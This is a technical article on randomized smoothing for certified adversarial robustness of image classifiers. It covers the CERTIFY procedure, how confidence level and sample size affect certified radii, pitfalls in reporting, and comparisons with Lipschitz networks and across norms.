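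This does not establish how robust a particular network is. If f is a two-class linear classifier, its boundary is flat and the certificate gives the true distance to it. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a base classifier on the number line that returns class B between −t and t and class A everywhere else. With σ = 1 and t = 0.668, noisy copies of the input 0 land outside the interval 50.4% of the time, so the smoothed classifier returns A with a certified radius of only 0.01. Noisy copies of any other input land inside the interval less often, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and no change to the input can alter its answer.

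To test how loose the certified radius is, Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25. They used 20-step PGD, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies at each step. They searched for adversarial examples beyond the certified radius R of images that the model classified correctly. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%, so for about half of the images the certified radius was more than half of the true one. The rest may be robust beyond 2R, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples within that distance. Cohen and colleagues optimised only a stand-in for the attacker's real goal and said that effective attacks on smoothed classifiers were outside the scope of their paper. A weak attack makes the certificates look looser than they are, but it can't raise the certified accuracy.

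Certifying larger radii for the same smoothed classifier requires knowing more about f than p_A. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure how often f gives the right class under a second noise distribution. This rules out many of the half-space classifiers that the standard proof has to allow for, and it gave consistently larger radii on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In principle, one second distribution is enough to find the exact robust radius, but it must match the region where f returns a given class, and Li and colleagues note that such a distribution is hard to find for a neural network. Delattre and colleagues instead use a limit on how fast the base classifier's outputs can change.

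### From noisy copies to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so in practice the certifier estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY. It takes the base classifier, the input x, the noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and a failure probability α, and it works as follows:

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of x, run f on each, and note the most common class. Call it A.
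2. Draw n new noisy copies, run f on each, and count how many it assigns to A. Call this number k.
3. Compute from k, n and α a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above a half, return class A and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The lower bound in step 3 is due to Clopper and Pearson. It is the value of p at which a count of k or more would have probability exactly α. If the true p_A were smaller, a count this high would have probability less than α. The method makes no approximation, so the guarantee holds for samples of any size. Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 in most of their experiments.

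The certifier must not reuse the first sample in step 2. Suppose an input lies exactly on the border between two classes, so that f returns each of them half the time and any positive radius is false. If step 1 has already fixed the class, a false certificate requires an unusually high count for that class in the new sample, which has probability at most α. If the certifier picks the winner and estimates its probability from the same copies, an unusually high count for either class can produce a false certificate, so the chance of one can be twice as large. Reusing the sample this way is a small version of the flexibility that Simmons and colleagues described in psychology. Khilji and colleagues also draw a fresh batch after selecting the class, but mention a valid alternative that uses one batch and bounds every class before choosing.

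A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm. If A isn't the most likely class, its probability is at most a half, so the bound will exceed a half with probability at most α, and CERTIFY will almost always abstain. A hundred copies are therefore enough for the guess, although the estimate needs many thousands.

### One certificate in full

Take a CIFAR-10 image and a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5. Step 1 picks the class "ship". In step 2, the base classifier answers "ship" on 99,000 of 100,000 new copies. The observed share is 0.99, but the true probability could be slightly lower. With α = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.98899. The point with that share of a standard bell curve to its left is 2.29, so

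R = 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.15.

Using the observed 0.99 directly would have given a radius of 1.16, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius only slightly here. An attacker could shift all 3,072 colour values by 5 of their 255 steps and stay within the certified radius, and the smoothed classifier would still return "ship".

The failure probability comes from the random draw of the noise. In at most one run in a thousand, the noisy copies will be so unrepresentative that CERTIFY issues a false certificate for this image. If the certificate is true, no permitted change can alter the prediction, so the 0.1% is not an attacker's chance of success. The certified prediction may still be wrong, so the image counts toward certified accuracy only if "ship" is the correct class.

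### Accuracy in 2019

With one noise level chosen for each radius, Cohen and colleagues reported these certified accuracies, in per cent:

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | not given |
| 0.5 | 43 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 37 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 29 |
| 2.0 | not given | 19 |
| 3.0 | not given | 12 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but at the time no other certified defense had worked on ImageNet at full resolution. Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with a bound-based method from 2018 on CIFAR-10, using the same small architecture for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attributed this to the older method's training, which drove many of the network's weights to zero. Smoothing doesn't require a base classifier simple enough for a verifier to analyse.

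The ImageNet figures are higher than those for CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, probably in part because a higher-resolution image remains recognisable under more noise. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for a classifier that first averages each two-by-two block of pixels. The averaging halves the noise, so the developer can double σ without changing any prediction and certify twice the radius.

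### What has improved since

The theorem accepts any base classifier, but the radius is large only if f is right on most of the noisy copies. Ordinary networks rarely are. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for several earlier methods that use Laplace or uniform noise and certify ℓ1 changes, where the size of a change is the sum of the changes to all coordinates. The table shows two of them, with and without noise in training, in per cent:

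| Noise | Trained on noisy images | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | yes | 69.8 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 29.2 |
| Laplace | yes | 60.4 | 38.8 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Uniform | no | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Laplace | no | 12.8 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 10.2 |

Models trained without noise do about as well as a classifier that always gives the same answer. Such a classifier is perfectly robust and is right on a tenth of the images. The ℓ1 figures are not comparable with the ℓ2 results from 2019, because the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 and excludes most of the changes in it.

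Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Much recent work instead removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones and best known as the main component of image generators. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, the developer places a diffusion model in front of a strong ordinary classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier f. The proof still applies because it holds for any f. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival method based on Lipschitz networks, attributes further gains in smoothing's performance to diffusion models.

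As a result, the base classifiers are now much larger. Smoothing doesn't depend on the network's internals, which is most useful for networks of this size. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million on ImageNet, and a denoiser and classifier with 137 million in total on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), from the same family, has an accuracy of 88.6% on clean images.

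Denoising helps most at larger radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) compares many methods on CIFAR-10 and finds that certified accuracy falls faster with the radius for methods without a denoiser. But below a radius of 0.5, the best results in the comparison come from a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. Another method leads at radius 1.00 but is 3.1 points behind the best at 0.75. No single smoothed classifier is best on CIFAR-10 at every radius, and an author can often find a radius at which a new method wins.

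Some denoisers are random, so a developer can denoise each noisy copy several times and take a majority vote on the class. If each attempt independently leads to the right class 90% of the time, the majority of five is right 99.1% of the time, and the certified radius rises from 1.28σ to 2.38σ. When the right class wins fewer than half of the attempts, voting usually makes it less likely to be chosen. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports both effects on 250 ImageNet images, where going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy.

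Certification by smoothing takes a lot of computation. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, and *RRISE* (2026), a paper on faster certification, puts the total for all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them. *LipNeXt* lists the computation as one of two basic limitations of smoothing. The other is the chance of a false certificate, which it considers unacceptable for security-critical uses even below 0.1%. Reducing that chance requires drawing more noisy copies or accepting smaller radii.

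Some recent methods try to reduce computation by replacing part of the sampling with a model that predicts its results. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the class probabilities, then calibrates its predictions on held-out data so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability. This kind of calibration normally gives a guarantee on average over inputs that resemble the calibration data. The two kinds of certified radius are therefore not interchangeable, because CERTIFY's guarantee holds separately for each input, however unusual.

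## Setting the confidence level and the number of samples

An author who uses CERTIFY has to choose the failure probability α and the number of noisy copies n. Both choices change the radius the author can claim without changing the classifier. Drawing more copies usually gives a larger radius at the same confidence level. Raising α also gives a larger radius but allows more false certificates.

### What α refers to

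For a given base classifier, noise level and image, p_A and the distance to the nearest input that changes the smoothed classifier's answer are both fixed. Only the noisy copies are random, so α limits how often repeated runs of CERTIFY would issue a false certificate. If p_A is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, runs with 100,000 copies each return radii that typically differ from their average by about 0.005.

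The attacker cannot influence this probability. But if a certificate is false, some input within the radius changes the answer, and an attacker who finds it can reuse it. The rate of false certificates is probably below α. A certificate can be false only when the noisy copies give too high a bound on p_A, and even then it may be true, because many smoothed classifiers are robust well beyond the radius that p_A supports.

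A deterministic certificate, such as one from bound propagation or a Lipschitz network, has no sampling error, and running the certifier again gives the same result. But it depends on a threat model just as a probabilistic certificate does. For example, a proof for ℓ2 changes of length 1 doesn't cover changes of length 2.

### What more samples buy

Suppose 99% of the noisy copies agree and σ is 0.5. With α = 0.001, the radius depends on n as follows:

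| Noisy copies n | Copies that agree | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.911 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 0.987 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| no limit | 99% | 0.990 | 1.16 |

Drawing few copies understates a model's robustness, so a small n doesn't exaggerate a claim about a single model. But using a different n for each method can distort a comparison. In this example, if an author certifies a new method with 100,000 copies and an equally good older one with 1,000, the new method's radius will be larger by 0.16.

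The number of copies also sets a ceiling on the radius. The best possible result is that all n copies agree. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then the value of p for which n agreements in a row have probability exactly α, so pⁿ = α and p = α^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and is therefore robust at any radius. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ at this confidence would require about 10⁵ samples. Solving the formula for n gives about 218,000, so their figure is right only as an order of magnitude. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the radius, from about 5,100 for 3σ to 24 million for 5σ.

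The ceiling is visible in published results. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, certified CIFAR-10 classifiers with both 100 and 100,000 copies. At σ = 0.5 they obtained these certified accuracies, in per cent:

| ℓ2 radius | n = 100 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.8 | 42.7 |
| 0.75 | 15.3 | 32.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.9 |

With α = 0.001, the largest radius that 100 copies can certify is 0.7502, which is why certified accuracy is still 15.3% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0. Readers can use the formula to check any paper that states σ, n and α. A reported radius above the formula's maximum did not come from CERTIFY with those settings.

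### Many certificates at once

The guarantee applies to one image at a time. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at α = 0.001 could produce up to 10 false certificates on average, and the chance of at least one could exceed 99.99%.

This limit applies to the share of tested images that receive a false certificate. The share of issued certificates that are false can be higher. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 8% of the CIFAR-10 test set, or about 800 images. If the other 9,200 are not robust at that radius, each had up to a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate, so about 9 of the 800 certificates, or just over 1%, could be false. The true number is probably much lower, because the chance approaches 0.1% only for images whose p_A is just below the value the radius requires, and most images are not that close.

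Cohen and colleagues show how to turn the published figure into a bound that allows for false certificates. Let m be the number of test images and Y the number that CERTIFY classified correctly and certified at radius r. An image on which the smoothed classifier is not truly robust enters Y with probability at most α. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to rise above its expected value, then limits how many such images Y contains. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true robust accuracy of the smoothed classifier on these images is at least

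(Y/m − α − √(2α(1−α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

They applied this correction to 500 ImageNet images with α and ρ both at 0.001. The corrected curve almost coincided with the original, so they left the correction out of their main results. The formula lowers their certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 48.0%. With 10,000 images, the reduction is about 0.2 points. The bound holds for a radius chosen in advance, so an author who first looks for the most favourable radius needs a smaller ρ.

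A simpler solution is to divide α by the number of images. Certifying 10,000 images at α = 10⁻⁷ each gives at least a 99.9% probability that all the certificates are true at once. In the example with 99,000 agreeing copies, this reduces the radius from 1.145 to 1.133.

### Repeated runs and early stopping

CERTIFY gives a slightly different radius on each run, so an author could certify every image k times and keep the largest. Each run can fail with probability up to α, and the largest radius is false if any run fails, so its failure probability can be as high as kα. With ten runs at α = 0.001, the author would report a failure probability of 0.1% when it could be as high as 1%.

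Keeping the best of ten runs gains the author little at n = 100,000. It would add roughly 0.3 percentage points to certified accuracy at radius 1.0, judging by how fast that accuracy falls with the radius in Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. The effect is much larger with few copies. If p_A is 0.97 and the author needs all 100 copies to agree, one run succeeds about 5% of the time, while at least one of ten succeeds 39% of the time. An author who wants to use all ten runs can combine their copies into one run of 1,000, or certify each run at α/10 and keep the largest radius.

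Adding copies until the radius is large enough breaks the guarantee in the same way. It is like adding participants to a study until the result is significant, one of the practices that Simmons and colleagues simulated. An author who draws 10,000 copies, checks the radius and draws more only if it is too small has several chances to get a bound that is too high. Readers could not detect this from the published figures, but anyone with the model can rerun CERTIFY with a fixed n. If p_A does not support a claimed radius, a fresh run will reach that radius with probability at most α.

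Early stopping is valid when the certifier accounts for it. For example, the author can plan three checks, after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 copies, and use α/3 for each. A confidence sequence is more flexible. It gives a lower bound after each new copy, and all the bounds are correct at once with probability at least 1 − α, so the certifier may stop at any point.

Such a sequence can be built by betting. To show that p_A exceeds some value p, the certifier starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before the base classifier labels each noisy copy, the certifier bets part of the money that the label will be A, at odds that would be fair if p_A were exactly p. If p_A is no higher than p, these bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the money does reach 1/α, the certifier can stop and conclude that p_A exceeds p.

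A certifier that bets everything each time multiplies its starting wealth by (1/p)ⁿ after n wins in a row. This factor reaches 1/α when p = α^(1/n), the same ceiling as before. Certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires p = 0.84, so 40 wins in a row are enough. A single loss would leave it with nothing, so practical methods bet less.

Voráček applied confidence sequences to randomized smoothing in 2024. According to *RRISE*, his method stops sampling once the radius estimate is stable enough. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares a betting version with standard sampling, using base classifiers trained on noisy images. The betting version took 1.2 seconds per image instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10, and 24.9 instead of 123.5 on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the standard method's at every radius tested.

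### Radii predicted without sampling

Other methods save more time by predicting the result of the sampling. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from a clean image, how the votes of 100,000 noisy copies would divide among the classes. Preparing the training data took 180 to 190 hours, but their smallest network then needed 18 milliseconds per image instead of 11.5 seconds.

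Their procedure draws only a few noisy copies, to confirm the predicted class. It then multiplies the predicted vote share by 100,000 and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound as if it had counted that many votes. The bound allows for sampling error in votes that were never drawn, but not for errors in the network's predicted share.

Those mistakes were large. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared predicted and sampled radii wherever both exceeded 0.25. Depending on the network and noise level, the prediction exceeded the sampled radius for 18.7% to 22.9% of all test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. Such a prediction may still be true, because sampling slightly understates the radius. But in the example with 99,000 agreeing copies, sampling lowers the radius by less than 2%, which can't explain errors of this size. The predicted radii are estimates rather than certificates, and Bhardwaj and colleagues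 acknowledge that the method needs a stronger mathematical basis.

The summary figures don't show the errors on individual images, because overestimates on some offset underestimates on others. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.75, one of the networks gave a certified accuracy of 33.0%, compared with 32.4% from sampling.

*RRISE* adds the missing allowance for prediction error. The developer takes M calibration images that were not used to train the second network. For each image, sampling gives a lower bound, correct with probability at least 1 − β, on the probability of the class that the network predicts. The developer subtracts this bound from the network's predicted probability to measure how far the prediction overshot. The developer then sorts the M differences from smallest to largest and sets δ to the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. With 1,000 images and γ = 0.01, this is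 the 991st, so the prediction overshot by more than δ on at most nine images. For a new image with predicted probability q, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

*RRISE* proves that q − δ is a valid lower bound on p_A with probability at least 1 − β − γ. This probability is an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, so the network can still overestimate p_A by more than δ on a particular image. It will then do so every time, and an attacker can look for such images. By contrast, if CERTIFY returns a false certificate, a second run with fresh noise will probably correct it.

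The failure probability is also harder to reduce, because γ cannot be smaller than 1/(M + 1). A failure probability of one in a million would take about a million calibration images. But *RRISE* reports certified accuracy within 0.84 points of standard sampling with up to 10,000 copies, and estimates that the method saves computation overall after about 100,000 images.

The Laplace-based method offers a weaker guarantee. It uses its linear approximation of the network to fit a standard probability distribution to the noisy class scores. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from 100,000 samples of that distribution, which are quick to draw because they don't require running the network. The bound accounts for sampling error, but the algorithm doesn't correct for errors in the approximation. The paper bounds the error of the fitted distribution only when the scores vary little, and that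 bound contains an unspecified constant. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, and σ = 0.5 is not small.

The paper's own results suggest that this matters. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, it reports a certified accuracy of 75.2% with the Laplace-based method and 0.0% with standard sampling. A radius of 1.0 requires p_A to be at least 0.977. If the smoothed classifier reached that value for the correct class on three quarters of the images, standard sampling with 100,000 copies would have certified nearly all of them. Instead, standard sampling returned the correct class on only 8.4% of the images, even with no radius required. Unless the two methods' figures come from very different networks, most of the radii from the Laplace-based method are not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier.

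### Whether a small chance of error is acceptable

*LipNeXt* objects to probabilistic certificates on the grounds that security-critical uses need absolute guarantees. It accepts that authors can reduce α, but argues that this requires significantly more noisy copies when the computation is already prohibitive.

The formulas show what a smaller α would cost. The table gives the certified radius for σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies:

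| α | 99,000 copies agree | All copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.145 | 1.91 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.135 | 1.82 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.128 | 1.77 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.122 | 1.73 |

Lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ makes false certificates a million times less likely and reduces the radius by 1.5% in the first case and about 7% in the second. Keeping the original radius requires three to four times as many copies. Cohen and colleagues also varied α on ImageNet and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it. The slope of their results at σ = 0.5 suggests that lowering α to 10⁻⁹ would reduce certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by only about 0.2 percentage points.

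The objection is more serious for a system that certifies images as they arrive, because each submission gives an attacker another chance of a false certificate. A thousand submissions could be enough to expect one at α = 0.001, whereas it would take a billion at α = 10⁻⁹. The operator should therefore set α according to how many images the system will handle over its lifetime, though no value will satisfy someone who requires a guarantee with no chance of error.

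*LipNeXt* offers a deterministic alternative, a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. The network uses operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations, shifts of parts of the image data to neighbouring positions, and absolute values. Its ImageNet versions have one and two billion parameters, compared with at most 86 million for the earlier models in the paper's comparison. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

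The table compares its results on all 1,000 classes with an earlier Lipschitz network and with smoothing, in per cent:

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LipNeXt*, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| *LipNeXt*, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues), σ = 0.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 |

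*LipNeXt* improves greatly on the earlier network at radius 1, but its certified accuracy is still almost 15 points below smoothing results from 2019. Correcting the smoothing figure for false certificates would close only about one point of that gap. An author who can accept a very small α would therefore lose a lot of certified accuracy by choosing an absolute guarantee at this radius.

At small radii on CIFAR-10, however, *LipNeXt* does better than the 2019 smoothing results. With generated images added to its training data, it certifies 68.6% of the test images at a radius of 72/255 (about 0.28), while smoothing reached 61% at 0.25. Newer smoothing methods have improved on that 61%, but they still run the network many times per image. *LipNeXt* points out that most evaluations of smoothing have therefore used subsets of at most 1,000 test images.

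## Choosing the norm, the radius and the noise level

A defender who replaces attacks with certificates no longer chooses the attack, but still chooses which attacks the certificates cover by setting the norm and the radius. With randomized smoothing, the noise level σ also limits which radii the defender can certify. For one ImageNet model from 2019, certified accuracy is 49% at a radius of 0.5 and zero at a radius of 1.0, and both figures are valid.

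### Converting between norms

Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. *LipNeXt* reports results on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which permits far less change overall than the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 common on CIFAR-10, even though the number is several times larger.

To convert between them, suppose a certificate covers every change of ℓ2 length up to r, and an attacker may change each of the d colour values by at most ε. The attacker makes the longest change by moving every value by the full ε, which gives a length of √(ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d. The certificate covers everything this attacker can do only if ε√d is at most r. The largest ℓ∞ radius it guarantees is therefore

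ε = r/√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so √d is about 55. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, so √d is about 388. The same ℓ2 radius then guarantees very different ℓ∞ radii:

| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 9.2/255 | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 13.8/255 | 2.0/255 |

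The *LipNeXt* ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.09/255 on ImageNet. Image files usually store colours in whole steps of 1/255, so an attacker who stays within the ℓ2 radius can change at most 1,296 of an image's 150,528 values, and can change that many only by one step each.

Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 also loses a lot. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one colour value, so an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only ε. For ε = 8/255, that is about 0.03. A model with strong certificates in one norm may therefore have almost none in the other.

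The norm can also decide which method looks better. To cover ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best model that Cohen and colleagues trained in 2019 certified 14% of the test images at a radius of 1.5, so it certifies at most 14% at 1.74. SortNet, the Lipschitz network designed for the ℓ∞ norm, certified 40.39% at 8/255. At 2/255 the required ℓ2 radius is 0.43, where the 2019 smoothing models certify between 43% and 61%, compared with about 64% for the best networks certified by branch and bound. Newer smoothing methods would narrow these gaps, but an author who prefers smoothing still has a reason to report ℓ2 results.

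### Whether other noise could do better

The factor of √d comes from Gaussian noise, which spreads equally in all directions and so suits the ℓ2 norm. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give equally natural guarantees for other norms. Three papers from the following year showed that changing the noise gains little for ℓ∞.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every possible base classifier, whenever the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than some probability t. Shifting such noise by a permitted change can alter the probability of any event by at most t, because otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift and change its answer. But the permitted changes include shifts of length ε√d in many perpendicular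 directions, and the noise must be wide enough to hide all of them. Blum and colleagues proved that for 99% of the colour values, the variance of the noise must be at least proportional to

ε²d(1 − t)/t².

The standard deviation therefore has to grow in proportion to √d, whereas a constant σ is enough for the ℓ2 norm. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do.

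*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) gives a limit with explicit constants. If the noise is independent for each colour value and has standard deviation σ, the certified ℓ∞ radius cannot exceed

σ/(2√2·√d) × (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the limit is 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves 2.3σ/√d, so a better choice of noise could at most triple the radius in this case.

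*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar limit for every certifier that uses only the probability of the correct class under noise, and points out that a certifier could avoid this limit by collecting more information about the base classifier. It mentions one method that does so but is 100 times slower. Another method, double sampling, also measures the base classifier under a second noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review, reports a proof that double sampling can certify ℓ2 radii that grow in proportion to √d. Dividing such a radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink as images get larger. However, this growth rate does not determine how large the radius will be for a particular network.

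Blum and colleagues are too pessimistic about photographs when they argue that the required noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information in a high-dimensional image and leave a trivial classifier. Covering 8/255 on ImageNet takes an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, σ must then be at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range of colour values. But if the classifier first averages each seven-by-seven block of pixels, the photograph becomes a 32-by-32 image. This weakens the noise, as does the two-by-two averaging that Cohen and colleagues studied. Here the noise falls by a factor of seven to 0.46, which is also the least that can cover 8/255 on an image of CIFAR-10's size. The extra resolution therefore doesn't help, but the classifier can still certify as many photographs as it could if they had been 32 by 32 from the start.

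### How large a radius to claim

Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25 classifies 77% of the test images correctly and certifies 61% at radius 0.25, 42% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.75. An author who reports only the smallest radius shows the highest certified accuracy, but readers also need to know which attacks that radius excludes.

An ℓ2 certificate with a small radius leaves out many realistic changes to an image. Suppose a sticker in front of a camera covers a square of 50 by 50 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, or 5% of the image. If it changes each colour value in the square by half the range, the change has an ℓ2 length of 43, while the largest radius in the 2019 ImageNet results is 3. Brightening the whole photograph by a tenth of the range gives a length of 39, though a person would hardly notice a difference in what the picture shows. A valid certificate at radius 3 does not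 cover either change.

A radius can also be too large. True robust accuracy compares the model's answer for every altered image with the original image's class, y, so it assumes that y remains correct throughout the perturbation set. No certifier checks this assumption. If a permitted change turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, the certificate guarantees that the model will wrongly answer 3.

MNIST pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no model can be robust on both a 3 and a 7. At 0.4, the attacker can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new stroke at 0.4 on the black background, which may be enough to change the digit.

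*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested this on a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. The paper calls its altered images invariance-based adversarial examples, because the alteration changes the true class but not the model's prediction. The experimenters generated some of these images automatically, made others by hand, and asked people to label them. The model's predictions matched the human labels on 60% of the automatically generated images and 12% of the hand-made ones.

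The certificates were still valid, since the model gave the same answer across the perturbation set. The 12% comes from images that the experimenters designed to change class, so it is not an error rate for ordinary images. But some of the successes counted in the 87% are cases where the model ignores differences that people consider decisive. A model with higher certified accuracy at this radius could even do worse on altered images. An author can test for the problem by altering images as far as the radius permits and asking people whether the original label still fits. Random noise of the same size would not be a fair test, because it rarely forms a stroke.

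### A different noise level for each radius

Smoothing gives the author another choice, the noise level σ. More noise makes larger radii possible but also makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate base classifier for each σ, because certified accuracy fell when the noise in training did not match the noise in certification. Their ImageNet results, in per cent, were:

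| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
| Best σ for each radius | – | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros come from the ceiling on the radius, which is about 3.8σ with the 100,000 copies used here. Papers on smoothing often report only the bottom row. Each figure in that row is valid for some model, but no single model achieves them all. An operator who deploys the model with σ = 0.25 gets 49% at radius 0.5 and no certificates at radius 1.0. The model with σ = 1.0 has certificates at radius 3, but its ordinary accuracy is 23 points lower and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 11 points lower.

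The operator can't run all three models on each image and keep the largest radius, because the smoothing theorem assumes a σ that does not depend on the input. If the system picks σ after looking at the image, an attacker's change might make it pick a different σ and return a different class, so certifying such a system requires a new proof.

The best-σ row fairly describes what a method can do, provided that every method's best result is taken over the same noise levels. If an author tests a new method at all three noise levels but an older one only at σ = 1.0, the new one will appear to lead by 11 points at radius 0.5, by 4 at 1.0 and by 3 at 1.5, even if both methods perform identically, with the results in the table.

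Listing σ and ordinary accuracy next to each certified figure makes the practice visible, and Cohen and colleagues do so in their summary table, though one row contains a mistake. For radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, the table lists σ as 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and ordinary accuracy as 67%, 57%, 57% and 44%. But a model with σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius of 2, because its ceiling is 1.91. A reader who knows the ceiling formula could find this mistake without running any code. The paper's appendix attributes the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 to the model with σ = 1.0, so certifying that radius lowers ordinary accuracy by 13 points more than the summary table suggests.

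### Certificates for brightness and rotation

Brightening or rotating an image produces a large change in the ℓ2 norm, but each transformation depends on only one number, the amount of brightening or the angle. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) used this to extend smoothing to such transformations in *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing).

Brightness is the easier case. Adding b₁ to every colour value and then b₂ is the same as adding b₁ + b₂ once, as long as nothing cuts off values beyond black or white in between. The smoothed classifier can therefore make copies of the image with random changes in brightness instead of random pixel noise. If the brightness change has standard deviation s, an attacker who brightens the image by b only moves the centre of that distribution by b. The argument behind the smoothing theorem then applies to this single number, and the certifier can guarantee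 every brightness change smaller than

sΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels. With s = 0.4, covering every change up to 0.4 requires the correct class to win on 84% of the copies. On ImageNet, a change of 0.4 has an ℓ2 length of 155, about fifty times the largest radius in the 2019 results.

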